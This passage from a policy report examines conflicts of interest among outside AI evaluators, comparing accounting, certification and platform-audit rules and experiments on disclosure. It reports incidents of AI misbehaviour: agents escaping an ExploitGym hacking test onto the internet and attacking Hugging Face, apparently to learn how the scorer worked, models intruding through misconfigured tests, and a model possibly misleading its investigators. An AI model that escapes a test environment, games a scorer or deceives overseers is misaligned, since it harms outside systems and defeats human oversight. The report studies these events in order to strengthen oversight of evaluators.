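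The same framework applies to AI. ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) covers bodies that certify AI management systems against ISO/IEC 42001. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1 and adds requirements, such as for auditors' knowledge of AI. These bodies certify that a developer has suitable policies and controls, so their certificates cannot replace a test of whether a particular model is dangerous.

Laboratory testing is closer to model testing. Clause 4.1 of ISO/IEC 17025 (2017) requires a laboratory to identify risks to its impartiality and show how it eliminates or minimises them. Clause 7.1.1 requires it to tell the customer which tests it will send to another provider and to get the customer's approval. A customer can therefore refuse a subcontractor in advance, which Section 405 doesn't expressly allow a client's board to do.

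If a laboratory discovers that some of its work did not follow its own procedures, clause 7.10 requires it to evaluate the significance of the problem and, where necessary, notify the customer and recall the work. A subcontractor's hidden shareholding could lead to such a notice if the laboratory's procedures prohibit it. But the laboratory decides whether notice is necessary, and the customer may be the manager who ordered the test. When a company is testing its own product, that manager could receive the notice without the board learning of the problem.

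### Audits of large online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (2022) requires very large online platforms and search engines, meaning those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the European Commission has designated, to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. Article 37(3) sets conditions for the auditor:

- It may not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must commit not to sell them for 12 months afterwards.
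- It may not have audited the platform under the Act for more than ten consecutive years.
- Its fee may not depend on the result.

A component auditor need only stay independent until the lead auditor issues the group report, so it might hope to sell consultancy to the client the following month. The Act's 12-month wait after the audit delays such a reward, although an auditor could still go easy on a platform in the hope of auditing it again next year.

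These conditions also cover subcontractors, because the Commission's rules for conducting the audits, Delegated Regulation 2024/436, include them in the definition of "auditing organisation". Each firm must be independent, but the firms may combine their expertise to meet the competence requirements. The platform being audited must itself check that the conditions are met before it appoints the auditor.

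The Act partly makes up for this through public disclosure. The audit report must contain a declaration of interests under Article 37(4). Article 42 requires the platform to send the report to the Commission and its national regulator, and to publish it within three months of receiving it, though the platform may leave out confidential information. An outside reader can learn about ties that a US audit report would not mention.

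The platform's governing body, which the Act calls its management body, has a less direct role. Article 41 requires each platform to have compliance officers who are independent of its operations and organise its side of the audit. Their head reports directly to the management body and may warn it about non-compliance. If she learned that a subcontractor owned shares in the platform, she could tell the management body without going through other executives. But neither the Act nor the Delegated Regulation requires the auditor to seek that body's concurrence, and the management body cannot waive the Act's conditions for auditors.

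All these regimes require some disclosure of conflicts and cover subcontractors in some way. Only IESBA's standards for audits and sustainability assurance require the board's agreement to use a subcontractor's work after a breach.

| Feature | International audit code | Sustainability assurance | US audits | Certification and testing | EU platform audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Component auditor, then lead auditor | Component firm, then lead practitioner | Other auditors, to the lead auditor; each auditor for itself and its affiliates | Certification staff and contractors; laboratories, for faulty work | The auditor, in a declaration of interests |
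| Who receives the report | Lead partner, then the client's board | Lead practitioner, then the client's board | The client's audit committee | The certification body; the laboratory's customer | The platform, regulators and the public |
| How soon | Promptly, then as soon as possible | Promptly, then as soon as possible | Before a firm accepts a client, then at least yearly | No fixed deadline | With the audit report |
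| Subcontractors covered | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whether the recipient can refuse the work | Yes, by withholding concurrence | Yes, by withholding concurrence | No specific veto, but the committee can replace the lead auditor | Before work starts, clients can object to auditors and laboratory customers can refuse subcontracting | No specific veto for the management body |
| Whether agreement after a breach makes the work usable | Yes, if the lead partner also accepts it | Yes, if the lead practitioner also accepts it | No, the SEC may still object | No such step | No such step |

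## Does reporting a conflict to a board change anything?

A report to the board probably does little good unless something else changes. US auditors have repeatedly failed to tell audit committees what they were required to tell them. In experiments, people who hear about an adviser's conflict of interest tend to discount the advice too little, and some advisers give worse advice after disclosing a conflict. The evidence for removing the conflict is much stronger, though it comes from a field trial that changed several things at once. Section 405 of the accountants' code combines a report with a power to refuse the work, and the evidence on that combination is mostly indirect.

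### Whether auditors make the reports

In July 2023 the PCAOB sanctioned five firms after a "sweep", in which it asks several firms at once about the same requirement. This sweep examined what auditors tell audit committees. Three of the firms had provided services to audit clients without the committee's advance approval. The other two had not told a committee about other firms' planned part in an audit, or had not documented telling it.

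In November 2023 the PCAOB sanctioned six more firms, all for failing to tell audit committees about other participants in the audit. They included Deloitte's firm in Luxembourg and KPMG's firms in Argentina and Brazil, so the problem was not limited to small firms with few compliance staff. In February 2024 the PCAOB sanctioned another four for failing to make required communications to audit committees, and one of them, SW Audit of Australia, had also failed to meet independence requirements. Four more orders in September 2024 brought the total to 19 firms and $835,000 in fines, or about $44,000 per firm. All the firms settled without admitting or denying the findings.

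The PCAOB's announcements don't give the number of firms it examined, so these cases can't show how common the failures are. Most of the cases also concern an earlier step than reporting a breach. But a committee that doesn't know a firm is working on the audit has no reason to ask about that firm's ties.

In December 2025 the PCAOB (2025) censured TPS Thayer, an audit firm in Sugar Land, Texas, fined it $100,000 and required certain remedial actions. TPS Thayer had signed five audits of two companies based in China. Three were of Ostin Technology Group, for the financial years ending in September 2020, 2021 and 2022, and two were of Huadi International Group, for the years ending in September 2021 and 2022. TPS Thayer left out an accounting firm in China, called Firm A in the PCAOB's order, that did much of the work on all five audits. *PCAOB Censures and Fines Texas Firm for Audit Failures*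 (Bramwell, 2025) quotes the order at length.

A firm must register with the PCAOB before it plays a "substantial role" in a company's audit, which includes doing 20 per cent of the work. Firm A had not registered, but it did more than 20 per cent of the hours in each of the five audits and at least 49 per cent in four of them, according to King & Spalding's *PCAOB Sanctions U.S. Audit Firm for Supervision and Disclosure Failures* (2025). TPS Thayer did not properly disclose Firm A's participation to the audit committees or to the public on Form AP, the filing that names other firms in an audit. The PCAOB also found that TPS Thayer had not planned the audits properly or reasonably supervised Firm A.

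Firm A's participation was undisclosed, but the PCAOB announced no finding that the firm had improper ties to either company. TPS Thayer could not have reported a breach by Firm A without also revealing Firm A's role. An auditor that has concealed or overlooked a subcontractor therefore has an extra reason not to report that subcontractor's conflicts.

The PCAOB blamed the missing disclosures on TPS Thayer's inadequate policies, which did not address substantial work by other firms. That suggests carelessness could be enough to keep a committee uninformed. The problem also took a long time to correct, as the sanction came more than five years after the end of the first financial year.

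Regulators may now be finding fewer of these failures. *2025 Enforcement Activity Involving Auditors* (Forman and Karageorge, 2026) counts 37 PCAOB enforcement actions in 2025, of which three (8 per cent) alleged ethics or independence violations, down from about nine a year (19 per cent) in 2022–2024. This fall does not show that auditors have become more careful, because the PCAOB brought 31 of the 37 actions before its chair resigned in July 2025, and its 2026 budget cuts enforcement funding by 15 per cent.

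Enforcement records also contain little about what happens when an auditor does report a breach. Under the PCAOB staff's guidance, shareholders may never learn of the auditor's notice or the committee's answer, so published cases tend to involve reports that auditors failed to make. Even a full set of company filings would be hard to interpret, because the audit firms that look hardest for breaches will probably report the most. Companies with reported breaches could therefore have better auditors than companies without them.

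### How disclosure affects advice

Experiments avoid this problem because the researchers decide who has a conflict and who discloses it. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports the best-known one. "Estimators" guessed the value of a jar of coins and earned more for accurate guesses. "Advisers" had better information about the jar and suggested a value to the estimators.

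The researchers compared three groups. In one, advisers earned whatever their estimators earned, so they had no conflict. In the other two, advisers earned money only if the estimators guessed too high. One of these groups disclosed this in a handwritten note that came with the advice, and the other did not.

*The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) summarises results showing that advisers with a conflict exaggerated more when they disclosed it, and that estimators did not discount the advice enough to make up for this. Disclosure therefore left the advisers with more money and the estimators with less.

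An invented example shows how this can happen even if the estimators become more sceptical. Suppose a jar holds $20. Without disclosure, the adviser suggests $24, and the estimator takes off $1 and guesses $23. With disclosure, the adviser suggests $28, and the estimator takes off $3 and guesses $25. The estimator discounts the advice more after the disclosure, but the guess is $5 too high instead of $3.

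The researchers propose two reasons why advisers exaggerate more after disclosing a conflict. Some expect the other person to discount their advice, so they raise their figure to compensate. Others feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned, which psychologists call moral licensing. In a later study, participants judged misleading advice to be less unethical if the adviser had disclosed the conflict first.

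In a dissertation with the same title as the 2005 paper, Cain adds a reason why recipients discount conflicted advice too little. He argues that most people think of a conflict of interest as deliberate corruption, although research suggests the bias is more often unintentional. Directors who trust an evaluator's honesty could make the same mistake. They might correctly decide that nobody faked a result but never ask whether the testers stopped too early.

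Later work gives some support to the effect on advisers. In 2011 Cain, Loewenstein and Moore published a second experiment, in which people guessed the selling prices of houses with help from better-informed advisers. FORRT's *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, an entry in a database of replications, records a successful direct replication by Sunita Sah in 2019. Advisers again gave more biased advice when they disclosed a conflict, but Sah found little or no effect on the people they advised. She says the same was true of the 2011 experiment, whereas Loewenstein and colleagues report that the people guessing prices in that experiment earned less after disclosure.

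In other experiments, disclosure improved advice. Sah and Feiler (2020) cite three such studies in *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal*. The moral licensing explanation is also open to doubt. *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* reports three failed attempts, with 1,195 participants in total, to reproduce an earlier finding that people become less generous after writing about their own good qualities. These attempts did not test disclosure, so the coin-jar result could still be right even if moral licensing doesn't explain it.

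Evidence from medicine is mixed too. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* cites research on laws that make drug companies disclose their payments to doctors. After Massachusetts passed such a law, doctors prescribed less of several kinds of drug, both branded and cheaper generic versions, so it isn't clear that patients benefited. A 2012 federal law had little effect on average payments and led companies to pay larger sums to fewer doctors.

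Disclosure may work better by deterring conflicts than by warning people about them. Carnegie Mellon University describes three further experiments whose researchers suggest that disclosure can succeed if it leads advisers to avoid conflicts, since advisers without conflicts can advertise that they have none. If so, much of the benefit of a duty to report conflicts to an AI developer's board could come before anyone sends a report, for example by persuading a tester to sell her shares. But this would work only for ties that an evaluator can avoid, and an evaluator that needs the developer's permission to test its models can't easily avoid depending on the developer.

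### Whether a power to refuse helps

Estimators in the coin-jar experiment had to make a guess, whereas a board under Section 405 can reject the work. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain ran an experiment in 2010 in which recipients could also reject the advice they were given. "Choosers" picked one of two dice to roll for prizes. The first die had more than twice the expected value of the second, and about 92 per cent of people in a pilot preferred it. Some advisers would get a roll of their own only if the chooser picked the second die.

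When advisers with a conflict of interest recommended the worse of two dice, 52 per cent of choosers took the advice if the adviser kept the conflict secret, and 81 per cent did if the adviser disclosed it. Choosers who were told of the conflict trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that they did not want to imply that the adviser was corrupt, or to seem unwilling to help once they knew about the adviser's interest.

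Directors might feel the same awkwardness, particularly if the evaluator is in the room and they expect to work with it again. But unlike these choosers, directors can ask questions, take legal advice and order more work, and they have duties to the company. The 81 per cent figure is a reason to take the pressure seriously, but it can't be used to predict how often a board would give in.

The follow-up experiments are more useful to a board because they show ways to reduce the pressure. Choosers followed bad advice less often when they decided in private, had a cooling-off period first, or learned of the conflict from an outside source without the adviser knowing. Section 405 has some of this last advantage because the lead auditor, not the conflicted firm, speaks to the board, though the firm knows that the board will hear about the breach. An AI evaluator that reports its own conflict to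 the board in person is closer to the adviser in the original experiment.

A second opinion can also help. In the house-price research, however, people gave conflicted advice less weight only if they knew which adviser had the conflict and which did not, the conflicted advice was clearly biased, and they received both opinions at the same time. A favourable safety evaluation with a few missing tests would probably not look clearly biased to non-specialist directors. They would need someone to tell them what a thorough evaluation should have included.

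Sanctions are the closest thing in these experiments to the board's veto. Loewenstein and colleagues cite 2009 work by Church and Kuang suggesting that disclosure works better when recipients can punish biased advisers. They doubt that this is practical in most real situations, because bias is hard to identify. Section 405 partly avoids this problem because the board can refuse the work after a breach without proof of bias. Firms that expect to lose work after a breach have a reason to prevent one. This deterrent seems plausible, but a laboratory fine is a weak guide to how an audit firm will respond to losing a contract.

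In the dice experiment, a chooser who ignored bad advice got a better chance of a prize, but a board that rejects an assessor's work has to pay for new work and wait for it. In the case of the manufacturer's subsidiary, the refusal delayed the group audit report by five weeks. A board under pressure to release an AI model could find a similar delay hard to accept. A board can also have plenty of power and not use it, as happened at Enron.

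### Changing who chooses, pays and checks

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested the effect of reducing the conflict itself. Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential have had to hire an auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. As safeguards, the rules required audit teams to be recertified every two years and barred audit firms from serving the same factory for more than three years in a row. Auditors could also lose their certification for inaccurate reports.

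These safeguards were not enough. Before the experiment in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), regulators, auditors and factories all said that the system produced unreliable information. Factories often paid less for an audit than the measurements would have cost, which suggests that some auditors never took them. The regulator thought the reports were useless for enforcement and mostly reviewed them as a formality. Everyone involved already knew how the system worked, so nobody needed to disclose the conflict.

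The researchers worked with the regulator to create an alternative system and randomly assigned about half of the 473 eligible factories in two regions to it for the 2009 and 2010 audits. The other factories kept hiring and paying their own auditors. The new system had four parts, and the evidence for each part alone is much weaker than the evidence for all four together.

| Part of the new system | How it worked | Evidence for its separate effect |
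|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random | No separate estimate |
| Payment | A central pool paid a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, against an average of about 24,000 under the old system | No separate estimate |
| Checking | Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of readings, without warning | Tentative: under the old system, auditors reported more accurately if they had recently had a surprise check |
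| Bonus for accuracy, in the second year only | Auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the checks | Suggestive: reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, relative to the old system |

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also ran surprise checks on factories under the old system. The checks found that 59 per cent of them exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but their auditors had reported only 7 per cent as doing so. Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the legal limit. The new system cut these false reports by about 80 per cent, to roughly 5 per cent of readings.

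Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. They reported more pollution at the factories where the researchers had assigned and paid them than at the factories that had hired them directly. So the improvement did not depend on replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. Higher income alone can't explain it either, because it would have helped the firms do better work for all their clients.

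The factories polluted less in response to the more accurate reports. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories in the new system than at the others, mainly because the worst polluters had cut their emissions. Polluters had good reason to expect consequences, because the regulator had disconnected the water or electricity of nearly 10 per cent of the factories in the year before the study.

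Duflo and colleagues had too few factories to test each of the four parts alone. They argue that the parts support each other. A higher fee without checks would leave room for bribes, and checks without random assignment would let a lenient auditor keep attracting clients. The bonus has the best separate evidence, but that evidence holds only if nothing else changed the auditors' reporting at the start of the second year. A board that copied only one part should not expect the 80 per cent reduction.

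The result is also hard to apply to some kinds of AI testing. An engineering college can return to the same chimney and measure the same pollutant with the same method. Half of the checks in the new system took place within ten days of the audit. Another evaluator could repeat an automated model test in much the same way. Expert testing relies more on judgement, so two honest teams could reach different conclusions about the same model. A bonus for agreeing with the second team might then reward testers for being conventional and punish one who found something the others had missed.

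Auditors in Gujarat knew about the checks before they took their readings. If a board has an evaluator's work repeated only after learning of a conflict, it may correct that evaluation, but it can't change how carefully the evaluator did the original work. To influence the original work, a board would have to announce beforehand that someone else will repeat part of it, whether or not anyone reports a conflict.

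## What conflicts of interest do outside AI evaluators have?

Nearly every outside evaluator depends in some way on the developers it tests. Some earn fees from them, some also do other business with them, and those that take no money still need permission to test an unreleased model. These ties have mostly become public through press releases, readers' questions and the evaluators' own footnotes. Nobody is publicly known to have reported such a tie to a developer's board as a conflict of interest.

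The field is so small that evaluators can hardly avoid ties to developers. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, estimates that it has a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths with developers' staff during their careers. A tie on its own is therefore weak evidence of bias. It is more useful to ask how each kind of tie could affect a result, and what an outsider would need to see to judge it.

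| Tie | How it could bias a result | What an outsider would need to see |
|---|---|---|
| Fees, especially from one main client | The evaluator softens a finding to keep the contract | The client's share of the evaluator's income |
| Testers' shares in the developer | A finding that delays a release costs the testers money | Holdings, and the dates of any sales |
| Sales of training data, training environments (simulated tasks on which models practise) or safeguards | The evaluator tests something it helped to make | Whether the same people or materials went into both |
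| Need for access and for permission to publish | The evaluator avoids tests or sentences that might cost it the next model | The terms on time, scope and redaction |
| Staff who move between the two | Testers go easy on former colleagues or a future employer | Job histories and any waiting period |
| Common funders | The evaluator avoids questions that would embarrass a donor with money in the developer | The donors and their investments |
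| Purchase by a developer | The evaluator favours its owner's models over rivals' models | Ownership and board seats |

### Money and access

Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture combines two of these ties. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that employees of Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would work inside Anthropic to test its safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values. CNBC (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly because Anthropic considers the work important and urgent, although it thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

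Accenture also has a separate deal with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses. A damaging safety finding could make those tools harder to sell, so Accenture might have a reason to avoid one even if its testing fee were guaranteed. When NPR asked about the arrangement, Anthropic did not respond and Accenture referred it to the two companies' press releases, which did not address the potential conflict. In its announcement, Anthropic had at least discussed the problem of paying its own evaluator.

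METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, has a stricter policy on money. METR says in *Featured Research* that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and tokens, the units in which developers measure model use. It promises to reduce conflicts where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. METR relies on donations but, according to its *Why donate?*, cannot accept any made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies.

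METR's rule on donations seems to have once been looser. Barnes, who leads METR, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that it was open to donations from individual employees of AI labs. METR excluded senior decision-makers and kept these donations below half of its funding.

METR can also afford to turn money down. CNBC reports that in August 2026 METR announced about $71 million in commitments raised over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. Vals AI, a commercial evaluator that builds tests of industry-specific tasks, announced a $40 million funding round the same month. Its investors will presumably want it to earn revenue, whereas METR's donors do not expect a return. But METR has acknowledged that its work with non-public models and its free use of computing power give it an incentive to stay on good terms with AI companies.

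Outside evaluators may get little access to a model. According to NPR, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, five business days with the Astra model before release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and ended up with four. It disclosed this under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluation conditions. According to the standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

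A short test can mislead even if the tester is impartial, because a tester with less time will usually find fewer dangerous capabilities. The conflict of interest arises when, to be invited back, an evaluator accepts a deadline it considers too short or plays down the deadline's effect in its report. SecureBio published the shortfall, so there is less reason to worry that it played down the effect.

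Publicly funded evaluators depend on developers for access too. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that Anthropic gave the UK government's AI Security Institute an early version of a model on 22 September 2025 to test for misaligned behaviour.

Shared funders are harder to assess. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, supports several AI safety groups. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists an $8.5 million grant from it in April 2025. Dustin Moskovitz, who provides much of Coefficient Giving's money, was also an early investor in Anthropic. A grant recipient may therefore have a reason to go easy on Anthropic, but it is a weak one unless the funder takes an interest in particular results. An outsider would learn more from the grant's conditions than from the donor's name.

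### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, published FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems for measuring how well models reason, in November 2024. The best models at the time solved less than 2 per cent of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25 per cent. The same day, Epoch updated its FrontierMath paper to acknowledge OpenAI's support. OpenAI had paid for the problems and had access to most of them, including the solutions.

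The arrangement drew wide attention only in January 2025, when a user on the forum LessWrong wrote that many of the mathematicians who had supplied problems had not known about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied that Epoch had made a mistake. He said that Epoch's contract had barred it from disclosing the funding or OpenAI's access until around the launch of o3, and that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train its models on the problems. Epoch later explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and that Epoch would withhold the solutions to 50.

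OpenAI's access matters more than its payment. A developer that has the problems and answers could train a model on them. It could also test several versions of the model and announce the one that does best, which would inflate the score even without such training. Neither would require Epoch to do anything dishonest. There is no public evidence that OpenAI did either.

The 50 held-back problems offer a partial check, which can catch a large advantage from OpenAI's access to the other solutions but would probably miss a small one. Suppose a model solves 25 per cent of the problems whose solutions OpenAI has. If that access gave it no advantage, and the held-back problems are equally hard, it should solve 12 or 13 of the 50, though by chance it might solve anywhere from about 7 to 18. A score of 3 would therefore be a strong warning, but a score of 10 would reveal very little.

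In April 2025 Epoch tested the public version of o3, which solved about 10 per cent of the problems. Epoch used a newer set of problems, and OpenAI may have given its earlier version of the model more computing power, so the gap between this result and OpenAI's own score doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the problems. But for four months most readers had relied on a score that OpenAI calculated itself, on problems it had paid for.

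Many contributors and most readers learned of the tie only after OpenAI had announced its score. Neither Besiroglu's reply nor Epoch's later explanation mentioned a report to either organisation's board. The contract's secrecy clause need not have prevented such a report, because a company can normally tell its directors about its own contracts.

Epoch also lists $70,000 in funding from Coefficient Giving for FrontierMath in March 2025, soon after the dispute. Funding from a donor that does not build models can make a benchmark less dependent on a developer, but it doesn't change which answers the developer has already seen.

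Besiroglu had already replied to the criticism when he left Epoch in April 2025 and co-founded Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI developers. The move illustrates how easily someone can go from measuring models to supplying the companies that build them, though it does not show that he had favoured OpenAI.

### Meta and Scale AI

Scale AI earned most of its money selling training data to AI developers, including Meta, OpenAI and Google. It also tested their models and, from May 2024, ranked them publicly on its SEAL leaderboards. In February 2025 Scale announced that the US government's AI Safety Institute had chosen it as the first outside evaluator authorised to assess models for the Institute.

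Scale kept its test questions private. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* describes private evaluators as organisations that hide some or all of how they test. Secrecy makes it harder for developers to train on the questions, but also harder for others to check the evaluator's work. The same article explains that developers can choose training data that matches the format and content of a public test, which makes a model look better than it is. A firm that writes both training data and secret tests could recreate this problem by accident, particularly if the same people write both. Its data customers' models would then score well partly because they had been trained on similar questions.

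In June 2025 Meta agreed to pay about $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale, which ranked Meta's models. The stake carried no voting rights, which limited Meta's formal control of Scale. But Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta to lead its work on advanced AI and stayed on Scale's board. Scale already had a reason to please all its customers, and the deal gave it a reason to favour Meta over the others.

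Scale replied that it would remain independent and that Meta would get no access to other customers' data. Within days, Reuters reported that Google planned to cut ties with Scale, and OpenAI said it was winding down its work with the company and had begun doing so earlier. The reports mostly covered the risk that Meta would learn about its rivals' research, with little on whether Scale could still rank models fairly.

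Those customers could take their business elsewhere, but people who read the leaderboards could only trust the scores less. The coin-jar experiments suggest that these readers might not have discounted the scores enough. They would also have struggled to judge how much to discount them because they could not see the questions.

The tie became public when the companies announced the deal. Both boards presumably knew about an investment of this size, but neither is publicly known to have considered whether the evaluator's work was still usable. A warning to Scale's board would also have gone to Wang, so the board would have needed to exclude him from the discussion.

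### An evaluator whose own mistake is under investigation

Irregular is a commercial firm that tests how well AI models can hack into computer systems. In 2026, its misconfigured tests were involved in intrusions by models from several developers. Misconfiguring a test is not a conflict of interest, because a careless evaluator can still be independent.

Irregular has a conflict of interest once someone has to explain the intrusions, because its reputation, its contracts and possibly its legal liability depend on the explanation. If Irregular investigates the cause itself, it faces a self-review threat, because an engineer who set up a test may sincerely think the settings were reasonable and look for the cause elsewhere.

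The developers have a stake too. They would prefer the explanation that a faulty test let their models reach systems that should have been out of bounds. The evaluator would prefer the explanation that the models carried on despite signs that they had left the test. Both explanations can be true. A joint account won't necessarily balance these interests, because the two sides may want to keep working together and could settle on a vague technical explanation that blames nobody.

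An evaluator in this position should hand over its logs and settings and answer questions, but someone else should decide what went wrong. Its earlier tests should be checked for the same faulty settings, which may have made their results wrong whatever the evaluator's motives were. The mistake gives no reason to suspect bias in the results of tests that did not use those settings.

An evaluator that repeats its faulty test has a reason to want an uneventful result, because a second intrusion would be much worse for its business than the first. An independent observer could reduce the risk of bias without excluding the people who know the test best.

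A board would probably hear about a serious intrusion by its company's model. But it might hear only the evaluator's explanation, through the managers who hired the evaluator, without learning that the evaluator has a stake in how the intrusion is explained. No developer's board is publicly known to have been warned about this in Irregular's case.

### METR's investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been running its own copy of ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and the AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) taking the test escaped onto the internet. METR had not run this test, so, unlike Irregular, it had no mistake of its own to defend.

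METR had an interest in investigations of this kind. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR publicly called for AI companies to log such incidents and, ideally, let independent researchers investigate the worst. METR published that proposal on 28 July and reached an agreement with OpenAI the next day. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI asked METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, to carry out the investigation.

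Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher on contract to METR spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, concluded that about 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The investigators also thought the agents had mainly wanted to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. OpenAI's first public account, in July, had said the models were after the test's solutions, so METR was willing to publish a different explanation from its host's.

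METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth. This looks like a weak financial inducement, because it is less than 1 per cent of the $71 million METR had just raised and METR used it on the investigation itself.

A bigger concern is that METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, because about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack were Sol agents. METR found that Sol often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose record it was reading. In one case Sol failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. METR could not rule out that Sol had misled it on purpose, although METR noticed no specific case of Sol lying.

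OpenAI also controlled what METR could see. It first supplied about 80 records of agents' actions and reasoning, then about 200 more that it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR randomly sampled messages from the board and tried to find the agents that had written them. It could trace only three of the 15 messages about the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI repeated the analysis with more messages and found that the records covered roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity.

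OpenAI then invited METR back and supplied about 1,200 records, some of which METR already had. This time METR sampled 100 messages and found the exact action behind 93 of them. It concluded that the agents in its records were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the message board's activity. This check does not depend on trusting the developer, but METR could complete it only because OpenAI agreed to share more.

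The scope was still limited. OpenAI set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, although nearly all the records came from 7 July or later. The agreement covered seven questions, including one OpenAI had requested about whether the nature of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. METR could not examine how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, or how well OpenAI had investigated the incident. OpenAI did admit to some failures in its own report, which Forlini says makes clear that the company's monitoring was inadequate.

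OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report except the general scope and terms of the agreement. For example, it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, while METR's private version had more than 100. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, apart from the redactions the report points out.

METR was unusually frank about how its relationship with OpenAI affected the report. It wrote that its work depends on strong relationships with companies and that it did not want to discourage developers from inviting investigators in future. These considerations influenced its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, although it stands by its conclusions. In its earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR similarly admitted that it had tried not to invite obvious comparisons between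 companies on capabilities or safety. Readers still cannot tell which sentences METR would have written differently without the relationship.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls METR's work an independent investigation. A commenter on the LessWrong post of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* disagreed because OpenAI could redact the report and refuse METR access to the next incident. The commenter praised the researchers and blamed OpenAI for the terms. Another reader pointed out that OpenAI had let the researchers return twice when their access proved insufficient.

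The criticism is strongest on scope. METR traced messages, which gives readers a reason to trust its account of what the agents did that week. But the tracing doesn't help answer the questions METR had agreed not to ask, several of which concern the conduct of OpenAI's managers more than that of its models.

OpenAI (2026) said that its board's Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the company's review of the incident, and named METR and Redwood in an update to the same notice. OpenAI did not mention the evaluators' ties to the company in the notice or say whether the committee had discussed them. METR disclosed the free credits, the redaction terms and its wish for good relations in its public report on 26 August. If nobody had told the committee about these before then, it learned of them when the public did, after OpenAI had used METR's findings in its own report.

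## What do standards, laws and pledges require when an AI evaluator has a conflict?

Starting in 2028, an Illinois law will bar large AI developers from hiring an auditor if either company has a financial interest in the other. But it doesn't require anyone to tell a developer's board when an auditor loses its independence. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the board the auditor's full report, but they don't propose a separate warning about conflicts or a right to refuse the work. The voluntary AEF-1 standard asks evaluators to disclose conflicts, and at least one evaluator does so in its public reports.

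### Disclosure under AEF-1

In 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, published AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for independent evaluations. According to Brundage and colleagues, AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, and bars payment that depends on the results.

SecureBio, which helped to write AEF-1, has published the principles it follows under the standard. It asks some companies to cover the cost of their assessments and takes no money from others, and it discloses which arrangement applied in every public report. No developer may exercise organisational or financial control over its work. SecureBio also discloses any other potential conflicts relevant to an assessment.

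A ban on control leaves out much of what accountants would call a threat to independence. An evaluator that gets 60 per cent of its income from one developer would struggle to survive without that developer, even if the developer has no seat on the evaluator's board and no say in its budget. If that doesn't count as control, SecureBio's principles would require only disclosure, and readers would have to decide how much the tie matters.

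SecureBio shows each report to the developer before publication so the developer can point out confidential business information. The developer can't use this step to hide unfavourable findings. The developer's staff could learn about a conflict at this stage, but the principles bind SecureBio and don't require the staff to tell their board.

The principles contain no specific rule on subcontractors or on conflicts that arise during a test, though SecureBio has a separate conflicts policy. SecureBio publishes corrections when it finds an error or changes its opinion. If a tester's shares were discovered late, a correction would be a sensible place to disclose them, but the developer might have released the model by then.

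Outsiders can't easily check whether an evaluator has followed AEF-1. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* applies the standard to a set of evaluation projects, but judges their independence from visible signs because the contracts are secret. It uses "not documented" to mean that something wasn't reported, which doesn't show that it was absent. If a report doesn't mention conflicts, a reader can't tell whether the evaluator had none or failed to disclose them. SecureBio avoids this problem for funding by reporting when it received no money.

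### Guidance from governments and developers

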